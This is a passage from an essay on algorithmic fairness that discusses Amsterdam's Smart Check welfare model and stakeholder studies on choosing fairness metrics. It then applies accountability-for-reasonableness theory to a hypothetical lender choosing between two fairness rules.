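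These percentages come from labelled cases, not from everyone on welfare. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries. When base rates are low, the share of a whole group that is wrongly flagged is almost the same as the group's false positive rate. If 10% of non-Dutch and 6% of Dutch applicants had something to investigate, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rates would be 16.7% and 16.0%. The choice between either of these metrics and the false discovery rate would still matter. If the model also caught 60% of the real cases in both groups, 71% of non-Dutch flags and 81% of Dutch flags would be wrong. The city could have found out how much its choice of metric mattered by investigating a random sample of ordinary applications.

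### Reweighting and the pilot

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they changed how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled "investigation worthy", they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among the remaining cases, they did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and the label in the training data, so the model was less likely to associate characteristics common among non-Western applicants with a need for investigation.

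Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, the metric the city had chosen. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning, who joined at this stage, took the results as a sign that the project could continue.

The model became less fair on other measures. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The theorems allow several metrics to improve together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

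Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for nearly two years, criticised the reweighting in a letter to officials. He argued that a model that was fair to migrants overall might still be unfair to migrant women, that if the city corrected this, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

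In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation. The cut-off was probably too low, since the model had learned from data in which more than half the cases were positive. A higher cut-off would have reduced flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain.

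Openresearch.amsterdam, by contrast, reports that in the city's final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports deserves more weight on performance because it published the data behind its analysis. However, its reporters depended on the city to run their tests, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

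On bias, the two accounts are easier to reconcile, because the pilot covered only 1,600 applications. Suppose half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrong flags against 80, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would produce a relative gap that large only about one time in 30. The reversal may have been real, but a pilot of this size could easily have left the city unsure.

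De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted more time, perhaps 12 months, to test and improve it. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council endorsed his decision the following April.

### What the procedures achieved

Amsterdam ended its pilot within months of first using the model on real applicants, whereas the childcare benefits scandal went on for years. Rotterdam, which had used a similar system, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam's tests gave Groot Wassink evidence to act on, and he also had a motive in political accountability, in something close to Bovens's sense. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot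 with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

The city also gave its reason for choosing the false positive share, so outsiders could dispute it, and it let them check the results. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Lighthouse Reports believes this arrangement was the first of its kind. It revealed the bias against applicants with children, which the city's own analysis had not covered.

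Other procedures worked less well. City council members learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. The Participation Council had no power to stop the project, and the city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The municipality cited an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly, and promised a replacement (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Until then, the city would consult organisations that represent welfare recipients.

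The public record is also out of date. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as "out of use" but still contains the claims made before the pilot, including that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It contains no results from the pilot and does not name the metric. A resident who read only this entry could conclude that the model worked well and would not learn why the city abandoned it.

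### Whether to profile applicants at all

De Zwart accepted that the city had used every tool in the "responsible-AI tool kit", but he thought it had used them on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. That does not quite describe Smart Check, which looked for problems in applications people had already submitted. But the model flagged applicants because investigators had found problems with other people in similar circumstances, and someone can reasonably object to that even if the error rates are equal.

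In November 2023, shortly before Amsterdam stopped the pilot, De Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. For that system, the handbook's tree would lead to a different metric, one focused on the people the system missed.

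Van der Vliet and other advocates also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They worried more about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in circumstances, and the city's distrust of recipients. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker asked what else it could have done with that money, such as hiring more people to contact residents in person. She was glad that officials had been careful, but worried that their many protocols hid political questions, such as what kind of profiling is justified and what counts as bias. "That's something you cannot put into a checkbox," she said.

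De Koning's approach also has merit. He describes the project as scientific, because the city meant to find out whether the model worked and was prepared to stop if it did not. Without the experiment, the city might never have measured the bias of its own caseworkers. It was also not obvious that profiling was unacceptable, since the Algorithm Audit commission that considered a similar question in 2023 accepted it under strict conditions. But a pilot can only show how well a model performs. If the Participation Council was right that scoring applicants violated their rights, a successful pilot would not have made the scoring acceptable.

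The choice of which groups to protect was also political. The city corrected the model for nationality but not for sex, although the first version had also wrongly flagged men more often. It may have prioritised nationality because most of the parents in the childcare scandal were migrants or children of migrants. That is a sensible reason, but it does not justify the correction to parents who were worse off because of it.

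### Were the caseworkers better?

After the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Its analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The model had shown bias in the same directions during the pilot.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this part of the decision difficult. He said that stopping was a decision to return to a process with its own biases, even if it may look like making no decision. He thought many of De Zwart's criticisms of the model also applied to the caseworkers. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said her group had always maintained this, but she did not think it justified adding an algorithm.

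If Lighthouse Reports is right about the pilot, the caseworkers had one clear advantage, because they sent fewer people to investigators. The model's advantage was that the city could adjust it and test it again. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically, and asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard. A direct comparison might have helped, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the city could no longer make one because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

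Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No process could meet that condition. By Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem, no finite set of tests could give that certainty about a model, and caseworkers cannot offer it either. Applying the condition only to the model favoured the existing process by default. One possible defence is that a government needs a stronger justification to introduce a new way of suspecting people than to continue an old one. An opponent could reply that the age of the method does not help the people whom caseworkers wrongly investigate. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

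## Whether stakeholders can agree on a metric

Amsterdam's officials chose which metric to equalise, and the Participation Council could only advise. A city or a lender could instead let the people its system affects choose the metric. Researchers have tried this on a small scale, usually with an imaginary lender.

### Eighteen people and eight metrics

For *EARN Fairness* (short for "explain, ask, review and negotiate"), Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47 with no background in AI. The participants looked at a simple model that rates loan applicants' credit as good or bad and is right 76% of the time. In a one-hour individual session, each used an interactive tool that explained eight fairness metrics through text, charts and individual cases. They then ranked their top three and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. In a second one-hour session, they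 met in teams to agree on a metric.

| Metric | What the lender must do | First choices |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Approve equal shares of each group among applicants who are alike in a relevant way, such as having the same type of job | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Give an applicant the same answer if only their age, gender or foreign-worker status were different | 6 |
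| Consistency | Treat applicants with similar records alike | 5 |
| Equal opportunity | Approve equal shares of the creditworthy applicants in each group | 1 |
| Equalised odds | Do the same for both creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants | 1 |
| Demographic parity | Approve equal shares of each group | 0 |
| Predictive equality | Approve equal shares of the uncreditworthy applicants in each group | 0 |
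| Outcome test | Approve applicants so that the same share of those approved in each group is creditworthy | 0 |

The first choices add up to 20 because two participants each tied two metrics for first. Nobody put demographic parity first, although it is the most common metric in research and the one New York requires. Supporters of conditional statistical parity ("conditional parity" from here on) thought jobs, savings and credit history should count, and that it was fairer to compare people who were alike in these ways. Those who preferred counterfactual fairness or consistency, which concern individuals, worried that group averages hide differences between people.

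These preferences do little to help the lender choose between Rule 1 and Rule 2. Rule 2 satisfies equal opportunity, but only one participant put that metric first. The outcome test, which resembles Rule 1 but concerns approvals instead of refusals, was nobody's first choice.

The result also depends on how one counts the rankings. Conditional parity has the most first choices of any metric, but nine participants put an individual fairness metric first, split between two such metrics. Conditional parity wins clearly on other counts. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, it scores 36, against 23 for consistency and 21 for counterfactual fairness. It would also beat every other metric head-to-head, assuming participants preferred the metrics they listed to those they left out.

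### How the teams reached agreement

Luo and colleagues put people with similar preferences in different teams, so that each team would have something to negotiate. They asked each team for a result that every member approved, and did not otherwise intervene. One person missed the session, leaving two teams of six and one of five.

The first team voted to narrow down the options until it was split three to three between conditional parity and counterfactual fairness. After more discussion, it agreed to use conditional parity first and keep counterfactual fairness as a backup for applicants who complained. In the second team, members took turns defending their lists, but nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. The team finally agreed to put conditional parity first and add both individual fairness metrics as backups. The third team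 held a debate, which a few members dominated, and ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional parity second.

All three teams reached agreement by combining metrics, so how much they settled depends on what happens when those metrics conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with the same type of job apply for loans, and a score that ignores gender puts 60 of the men and 50 of the women above the cut-off. This satisfies counterfactual fairness as the study measured it, because changing an applicant's recorded gender would not change the decision, but it violates conditional parity. The lender can correct that by lowering the cut-off for women until 60 of them pass, but a man refused with the same score as one of the ten additional women could then complain that he would have got a loan as a woman.

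The first two teams' rankings of metrics favour lowering the cut-off, and the third team's ranking favours leaving it alone. The first team's plan would judge the man's complaint by the backup metric, which favours him. If the lender then approved every man in his position, the gap between men and women would reopen. The teams also agreed only on metrics and their order, not on how large a gap to allow. In the individual sessions, participants' limits for gaps between groups had ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points.

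Participants could agree on a metric without all being convinced by it. In her individual session, one woman objected to conditional parity. She argued that age can affect employment and credit history, so comparing only people with similar histories may hide a disadvantage. She later proposed the same metric to the second team as part of its compromise.

### Earlier studies gave different answers

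Six years earlier, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) had found strong support for demographic parity. The researchers recruited 100 online workers for each of two scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer. Each worker saw pairs of imaginary algorithms, with their predictions for ten people and the true outcomes, and said which algorithm was more discriminatory. The researchers used up to 20 answers from each worker to infer which of four metrics best matched that worker's judgements. Demographic parity was the best match for 80% of workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. The researchers had expected equal error rates to match the most workers in the crime scenario.

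The studies offered participants different metrics, which may explain part of the contrast. Srivastava and colleagues did not offer conditional parity, a refinement of demographic parity that some of their workers might have preferred. Demographic parity is also the easiest of the four metrics to apply to a picture of ten people, because it ignores the true outcomes. When the researchers calculated all four metrics for a smaller group of workers, 17 of 20 still matched demographic parity in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 did in the cancer scenario.

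Equal error rates had more support in a study of child-welfare screening. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight social work students and four parents about a tool modelled on Allegheny County's. They asked about three approaches to fairness for each of five characteristics, such as the family's race and the child's age. Participants supported equal error rates in 67% of their answers, equal shares of high-risk predictions in 43%, and leaving the characteristic out of the model in 42%. They could support all three rather than having to choose one. When they compared 14 pairs of individual cases, they were unanimous on only one pair.

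The same answer could also mean different things. Some participants thought the question was whether equal error rates are enough for fairness. Others thought it was whether fairness requires them, or whether anyone should force an algorithm to produce them. One participant rejected equal error rates because she did not want to make predictions less accurate for one group to match another. Another supported equal error rates but also opposed lowering accuracy. A vote count would put these two on opposite sides, although they may have agreed about what the agency should do.

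Other people's concerns do not fit a choice between metrics. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which nine employees of Kiva discussed how its website should recommend loans. Kiva is a non-profit that lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. The employees cared about who gets funded, but also about borrowers' dignity and lenders' freedom to choose. One thought a large, clear photo of a smiling face would attract lenders, and that this was unfair to other borrowers. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans were most deserving.

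The employees in each workshop agreed on three fairness indicators to monitor, such as how many loans get funded when they are close to expiring. They found it harder to combine the indicators into an overall assessment, partly because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. A lender's staff might similarly agree to monitor the precision and false positive rates of its flags but still have no view on whether to adopt Rule 1 or Rule 2.

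### When majorities go round in a circle

Even if everyone understands the options and has a clear ranking, a majority vote may not produce a winner. Three participants in the EARN study provide an example:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 5 | Conditional parity | Counterfactual fairness | Consistency |
| Participant 6 | Consistency | Conditional parity | Counterfactual fairness |
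| Participant 7 | Counterfactual fairness | Consistency | Conditional parity |

Whichever metric participants 5, 6 and 7 adopt, two of them would prefer a different one. Participants 5 and 6 prefer conditional parity to counterfactual fairness, 5 and 7 prefer counterfactual fairness to consistency, and 6 and 7 prefer consistency to conditional parity. Participants 5 and 6 each left one of these metrics out of their top three, so the table places it last, on the assumption that they liked it less than the two they included.

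Awarding points would produce a tie, because each metric has one first place, one second and one third. The group could vote on two metrics and then put the winner up against the third, but the metric that enters last would always win, so whoever sets the order of the votes would choose the metric.

These three people were never all on the same team, and the problem disappears when all 18 vote, because conditional parity beats every other metric. If three people ranked three metrics at random, a cycle would occur one time in 18. Discussion can also prevent cycles, even if people still disagree about which metric is best. If an odd number of people rank three metrics and all agree that a particular one is not the worst, majority votes cannot form a cycle. Cycles may therefore be uncommon, but a lender that promises to adopt whatever the majority wants needs a rule for handling one.

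### When the best option is not on the list

Voting also assumes that the options are the right ones. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines how San Francisco assigned children to public schools. From 2011, families could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm was designed to satisfy their preferences as efficiently as possible. The district hoped for diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools, but the system made segregation worse, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign it.

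Robertson and Salehi identify three assumptions behind such systems. The first is that people have fixed preferences among the options. But parents formed their rankings of schools by talking to other parents, and well-off white parents tended to favour the same few schools. The second is that preferences capture everything people need and value. Some families could not consider distant schools because they had no car and there was no school bus. An African American parents' council wanted better programmes in its own neighbourhoods, which nobody can request by ranking existing schools. The third is that some way of combining preferences gives the best result for the group. But the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

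Rankings of fairness metrics have similar problems. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reports that many stakeholders' priorities changed greatly during one project to allocate resources. Some at first thought only of their own access, then began to consider other people's poverty. That may be an improvement, but it means the result depends on when the researchers stop asking.

The lender's applicants also cannot use a ranking of eight metrics to say that flagged people should get smaller loans instead of refusals, or that the lender should not score them at all, as the Participation Council said of Smart Check. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), another study of credit ratings, left four of its 30 participants out of the analysis because they judged fairness by the information the model used, not by its results. That is reasonable in a study of outcomes,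 but a lender that left out such answers would exclude the people who disagreed with its question.

One remedy is to let people write their own criteria. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 people in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*. During the sessions, researchers wrote code for ideas their software could not handle. One participant wanted to check how often the model recognised good credit in foreign workers who had paid late before. Others made rules about the process, for example that gender should not affect the score. Writing their own criteria lets people say more of what they mean, but a group would find it harder to vote on 18 custom criteria than on eight standard ones.

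People also need to know what they would give up under each option. The tool in the EARN study showed how one model scored on each metric, but not what a lender would lose by satisfying it. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) propose in *First-See-Then-Design* that stakeholders see the achievable trade-offs before they choose. In their example, which uses German credit data, a lender that used separate cut-offs for each group could achieve a good outcome for the worst-off group and keep about 98% of its maximum benefit. Eliminating inequality between the groups would leave it with less than 75%. Someone who supports equality in the abstract may change their mind after seeing the size of that loss, or may decide that equality is worth it.

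### Does agreement make a metric fair?

If six loan applicants discuss the lender's two rules and unanimously choose Rule 2, the rule could still be unfair. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that research on lay opinions implicitly assumes that people are good judges of what is actually fair. The applicants' agreement may be evidence that Rule 2 is fair, but its weight depends on who they were and how they reached it.

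In the EARN study, 17 of the 18 participants had a university degree, and none represented a lender. The Kiva workshops included neither borrowers nor lenders, although employees tried to represent both. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of what people consider fair. Almost all the data came from Western democracies, and 23 of the studies took place in the United States. A metric that participants in such studies support may not suit a lender in Kenya.

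The six applicants might also misunderstand what they are choosing. Eight of the EARN participants found the tool mentally demanding, and one called comparing the metrics "mind-twisting". *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes a study that tested understanding by scoring people's answers to questions about a plain-language definition of fairness. The lender could use such a test to improve its explanations, but ignoring the votes of people who failed would take away their say in a decision that affects them.

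Unequal bargaining power is another reason for doubt. A rule that everyone must agree gives each person a veto, which protects minorities but favours those who can wait longer. An applicant who needs money this month may give in sooner than a lender's representative. Philosophers have proposed conditions for fair deliberation that would exclude such pressure, but a lender would find them hard to meet. The studies avoided the problem because their participants, like Jackson and colleagues' community auditors, had nothing of their own at stake. This also made it easy for them to compromise by adding another metric.

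Finally, a group can agree on a choice that harms people outside it. The cost of Rule 2 would fall on the lender's owners, or on other borrowers through higher charges. The 50 additional people who default may also end up in serious debt, and nobody can consult them because nobody can identify them in advance. If the lender's owners made the decision instead and unanimously chose Rule 1, the 50 reliable applicants in A whom it would refuse could also object that they were harmed by a decision they had no part in.

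### What affected people know

A defender of participation can reply that experts miss harms that are obvious to the people affected. Cheng and colleagues cite a tool for scheduling school start times in Boston. It was meant to cut bus costs, improve racial equity and suit the sleep patterns of children of different ages. Its designers overlooked the burden on families with children at several schools, especially poorer parents who could not change their working hours. The schedule lacked public support, so the city never adopted it.

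Experience can also correct the numbers that go into a metric. One of the social work students Cheng and colleagues interviewed pointed out that children under five are not yet at school, so fewer adults see them. Older children may be reported more often without being abused more often, so an analyst who treated report rates as the true rates of abuse could conclude that a tool was fair to both age groups when it was overlooking the younger children.

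This is a strong argument for involving affected people early, while they can still point out harms and suggest options that the designers have missed, but a weaker one for treating their agreement as proof of fairness. A panel of Boston parents with one child each might have approved the new start times unanimously, even though a parent with children at three schools could have explained what was wrong with them.

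## Fair procedure as a source of legitimacy

The lender will probably never persuade every applicant to accept Rule 1 (equal shares of correct flags) or Rule 2 (equal false positive rates), but it has to use one of them. Health services have faced a similar problem for much longer. They cannot pay for every treatment, and patients, doctors and taxpayers disagree about which ones to leave out. One influential answer is that people have reason to accept a decision they think is mistaken if a fair procedure produced it.

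### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed this answer, which they called "accountability for reasonableness". *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* traces it to US health maintenance organisations, insurers that provide care to members for a fixed fee. Badano (2017) writes in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism* that it has since guided policy in the British National Health Service, the Mexican government and the World Health Organization.

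Daniels considers health care special because health protects people's opportunities to pursue their plans in life, so society should give everyone access to it, whether or not they can pay. But this principle is too general to determine which treatments to fund. For example, a budget might buy either ten more years of life for one patient or one more month for each of 150 patients. The second option adds more life in total (12.5 years), but many people would choose the first. Some of them would switch if the larger group had 1,000 patients, and no principle of opportunity specifies how large the group must be before they should. Daniels finds the same gap when priority for the sickest conflicts with producing more health overall, and when giving everyone a fair chance of treatment conflicts with spending money where it does the most good.

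He and Sabin therefore ask what would give people reason to accept such a decision, and propose four conditions:

- Publicity: decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons appeal to evidence and principles that "fair-minded" people accept as relevant. Fair-minded people are those who want terms of cooperation that they can justify to one another.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can revise it in light of new evidence or arguments.
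- Regulation: somebody enforces the other three conditions.

*Does accountability for reasonableness work?* describes the framework as relying on the premise that people can agree on fair processes more easily than on principles. Daniels and Sabin write that such a process "determines for us what counts as fair outcome", so it would produce fairness as well as legitimacy. On a more modest version of the view, it produces only legitimacy.

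### From treatments to fairness metrics

Wong argues that the choice between fairness metrics has the same structure:

1. No system can satisfy every metric, and any choice among them favours some people's interests over others'.
2. People can reasonably disagree about whose interests should come first.
3. No principle is both precise enough to resolve the disagreement and acceptable to all sides.
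4. Somebody has to choose anyway.
5. The question is therefore which procedure would give people reason to accept the choice, including those who lose by it.

Wong draws on two ideas from philosophy to explain why the losers are owed a justification. The first is that it is normally wrong to impose a significant risk on people without their consent. Under Rule 1, a reliable applicant in A has an 11% risk of a wrongful refusal because of a choice somebody else made. The second is that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them. The argument has to rest mainly on the second idea, because requiring everyone's consent would let any single applicant veto both rules.

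In premise 2, Wong assumes that at least some of the options are equally justifiable, not that every preference is. The argument therefore does not support a lender that wants to refuse everyone in A.

Believers in moral theory will attack premise 3, because philosophers' failure to agree on a principle does not show that none is correct. But Wong's argument doesn't depend on showing that none is correct. If the lender's managers were certain that some theory favoured Rule 1, an applicant who reasonably rejected the theory could still ask why their certainty should decide whether she gets a loan.

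The analogy with health care is weaker when it comes to shared aims. Members of a health plan pay into a common fund and may all need it one day, so they share an aim, which Daniels and Sabin call "value for money" in meeting the members' health needs. A reason is relevant if it bears on that aim. A lender's owners and its applicants share no such aim. Wong's version refers instead to progress towards algorithmic fairness, but what fairness requires is itself in dispute. Wong is still entitled to apply the framework to companies, because Daniels and Sabin always meant it to cover private organisations, which answer to their shareholders first.

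### One lending decision under the four conditions

Suppose the lender prefers Rule 1, and a financial supervisor requires it to meet all four conditions before it uses either rule.

To meet the publicity requirement, the lender publishes both rules and explains that it prefers the first because Rule 2 would cost €450,000 more. Wong adds that the lender must explain in non-technical language what each rule would do and to whom, and that its choice is illegitimate if it can't. The lender could meet this requirement by saying "We turn away 11 of every 100 reliable applicants in group A and 5 of every 100 in group B", but not by saying "the model satisfies predictive parity".

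For relevance, the lender convenes a panel of owners, applicants from both groups and people who have defaulted. One owner says he has never liked dealing with people from A, and the panel dismisses this as a reason. Another owner points out that Rule 2 would add about €100 to each borrower's costs. A former defaulter warns that Rule 2 would leave 50 more people with debts they cannot pay. An applicant from A says that a reliable person's chances should not depend on her group. The panel accepts the other three points as relevant, discusses them for a day and narrowly recommends Rule 1.

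The procedure allows for revision and appeals, so a rejected applicant can ask an employee to review her case, and anyone can challenge the rule itself. A year later, the lender finds that it recovers more from defaulters than it expected, so each default costs it €4,000 rather than €10,000. Rule 2 would therefore cost only €150,000 more than Rule 1, or €3,000 for each additional reliable applicant. Applicants from A reopen the question, and this time the panel prefers Rule 2.

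Finally, the supervisor checks that the lender published its reasons, heard the panel and answered the challenge, but does not check which rule it chose.

The procedure helped by exposing a prejudice and letting a new fact change the outcome. But a panel with one different member might have kept Rule 1 and met the four conditions just as well.

Wong would have objected if the lender had skipped the discussion and just polled its applicants. He criticises a proposal to let online workers vote on which inputs an algorithm may use, because a vote only adds up preferences. In his view, people show respect for one another by giving reasons and responding to them, and in doing so they learn from those the system harms. That is a good argument for discussing before voting, but a vote is still needed, since the panel still disagreed after its discussion.

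### Which reasons are relevant, and how much they weigh

The relevance condition has attracted the most criticism. *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (Heinrichs, 2023) summarises three objections by the philosopher Alex Friedman, all of which apply to the lender.

Friedman observes that reasonable people disagree about which reasons to admit. Someone who thinks all lives matter equally may want to ignore patients' ages, while someone who thinks everyone should have a chance at a full life will want to consider them. The lender's panel could also disagree about whether past discrimination against A is relevant. People who agree on the reasons may still disagree about how much weight to give each one, and people also disagree about who is reasonable. Some think no reasonable person could leave the sanctity of life out of a debate on health care, while others think no reasonable person could expect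 them to take it into account. If an owner says that a lender owes applicants nothing beyond obeying the law, the panel could exclude him as unreasonable, but it would then be settling part of the dispute by choosing who takes part.

For fairness metrics, the most serious disagreement is about how much weight each concern should get. The two sides can usually see that each other's concerns matter. ProPublica's critics could care about wrongful high-risk labels and still care more about what a score means. The lender's panel agreed that an extra €100 in costs and a wrongful refusal both mattered, but that did not settle how many extra €100 costs should count as much as one wrongful refusal.

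Badano argues that the condition admits too much. Almost anything has some relevance to value for money, so agencies that follow the framework end up with long lists of criteria. His example is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which Daniels has praised. NICE decides which drugs the National Health Service must cover, starting from a treatment's cost for each year of healthy life it adds. If a treatment does poorly on that measure, NICE can consider factors such as the severity of the disease, whether the treatment is innovative, and whether the patients are children or near the end of their lives.

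Badano objects to this for two reasons. His first objection is that adding up benefits across people treats society as if it were one person. In the earlier example, each of the 150 patients stands to lose at most a month, while the single patient stands to lose ten years. No one person would lose the 12.5 years that outweigh her claim. Rawls made the same objection to utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total satisfaction. Badano's second objection is that committee members who have many criteria and no rule for weighing them must rely on intuition. They cannot fully explain their intuitions to others, so habit and vested interests, such as those of drug companies, can influence the result without anyone noticing.

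### Choosing what the worst-off party can best accept

Badano would replace the relevance condition with "full acceptability". Decision-makers would have to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept, where a reasonable person is someone also looking for such reasons. Since any decision produces losers, in practice they would choose the option most acceptable to the people who like it least. Wong adopts this condition for fairness metrics.

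Judging the rules by full acceptability can reverse the lender's decision. Suppose a loan is worth €5,000 to a reliable applicant. On the original figures, Rule 2 would give loans to 50 more reliable applicants, a gain of €250,000, but would cost the lender €450,000. Someone who adds up gains and losses would keep Rule 1. But if the lender passes the cost on to its roughly 4,400 borrowers, each of them loses about €100 under Rule 2, while each of the 50 applicants loses €5,000 under Rule 1. Full acceptability is based on comparing individuals' losses, so it favours Rule 2.

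That comparison left out the 50 additional people who would default. If a default makes a person €8,000 worse off, the largest individual loss occurs under Rule 2, and the answer changes back. Someone could reply that these people have a weaker complaint because they asked for their loans. That may be right, but it is a further moral judgement.

The answer can also depend on when the lender compares losses. Suppose, again ignoring defaulters, that a loan is worth only €1,500 to a reliable applicant. Before the lender has assessed anyone, Rule 1 raises a reliable A applicant's risk of refusal by 6.25 percentage points, an expected loss of €94. Rule 1 therefore comes out better, because that loss is slightly less than the €100 or so that each borrower would pay under Rule 2. If the lender compares losses after making its decisions, Rule 2 comes out better, because Rule 1 has left 50 identifiable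 people with a loss of €1,500 each.

Wong acknowledges that full acceptability doesn't provide a standard for ranking competing claims. He values it because it directs attention to the most vulnerable people and stops the lender from overriding their claims by appealing to overall efficiency. He also worries that it could exclude people who don't express themselves in rational arguments, and that pressure for consensus could suppress differences. He suggests allowing other ways of communicating, such as storytelling.

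### Acceptable reasons with unequal effects

Heinrichs notes that a rule can affect groups very differently even when everyone accepts the reasons behind it. A US policy once allocated donated kidneys to gain the most years of healthy life from each one, without considering race. But a transplant lasts longer when the donor's tissue matches the recipient's, tissue types vary between populations, and most donors were white. People of colour therefore received fewer kidneys. A later policy gave less weight to matching, which narrowed the gap but gained fewer years of life overall.

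Fair-minded people would probably have approved the first policy if they had looked only at its reasons. Heinrichs concludes that decision-makers must also measure how their criteria affect different groups. He agrees with Wong that they should explain these effects in plain language, but points out that someone has to identify them first. Algorithms can help, because running one on past data can reveal patterns of unequal treatment that the decision-makers never noticed.

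One method he describes measures how much it would cost a rejected person to get a different result. If a typical rejected applicant in A had to pay off €2,000 of debt to qualify and one in B only €800, the lender's appeals process would be harder for applicants in A, even if its wording were the same for everyone.

However, measurement, like an audit, still requires a choice between metrics. Heinrichs accepts that measurement cannot show which criteria are just, and that treating a measured difference as an injustice requires a further, substantive claim. He also warns that the tools may reflect their designers' views.

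### How much morality the repairs bring back

Of these proposals, Badano's depends most on moral theory. It draws on the philosophers Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon, and it rejects adding up benefits across people, a practice utilitarians consider reasonable. This is a problem for Wong, who assumes that no principle is acceptable to all sides. If reasonable disagreement prevents the lender from imposing utilitarianism on its applicants, it is unclear why the lender may impose full acceptability. Wong could reply that full acceptability is what it means to justify a decision to each person, rather than another theory of fairness. That plausibly explains why the lender should listen to everyone. It is less plausible as a reason to prefer Rule 2, because a borrower who has to pay €100 more can ask why her loss should not be added to those of the other 4,400.

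Heinrichs's proposal assumes much less. People with very different theories can agree that the lender should know what its rule does. Friedman's objections are harder to answer without adding moral content, because the obvious remedy is to define "fair-minded" more precisely, and any definition will exclude somebody's moral view.

*The ethical canary* goes further and argues that people can reasonably disagree about procedural principles, just as they can about substantive ones. Two people may disagree about whether defaulters should sit on the panel as sharply as they disagree about Rules 1 and 2. Procedure is therefore not neutral, but it may still be a better basis for agreement, because the original premise was only that processes are easier to agree on. Owners and applicants who strongly disagree about whether a reliable applicant's loan is worth €9,000 might readily agree that the lender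 should publish its reasons and hear complaints.

The position that survives combines moral judgement with fair procedure. A few moral judgements restrict the options, for example that prejudice is not a reason and that everyone affected deserves a justification, and people then use a fair procedure to choose among those that remain. Daniels and Sabin's bold claim holds only for that remaining choice, much as in Rawls's quasi-pure cases.

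### Reasons that everyone could share

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers a case in which a bank explains why it refused a loan and the customer rejects the explanation. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards prevail, but letting the customer's standards prevail would allow anyone with unusual standards to block even an accurate and responsible system.

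Binns proposes to resolve this with public reason, the idea that rules must be justifiable by principles that all reasonable people share. In an example he borrows from David Estlund, even if the Pope did know God's will, that would not entitle anyone to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Shared principles might include equal basic liberty and equality of opportunity. These principles bind customers as well as banks. If landlords used to favour members of one religion and a new scoring system stops doing so, those members cannot complain about losing their advantage, because they cannot defend it on shared principles.

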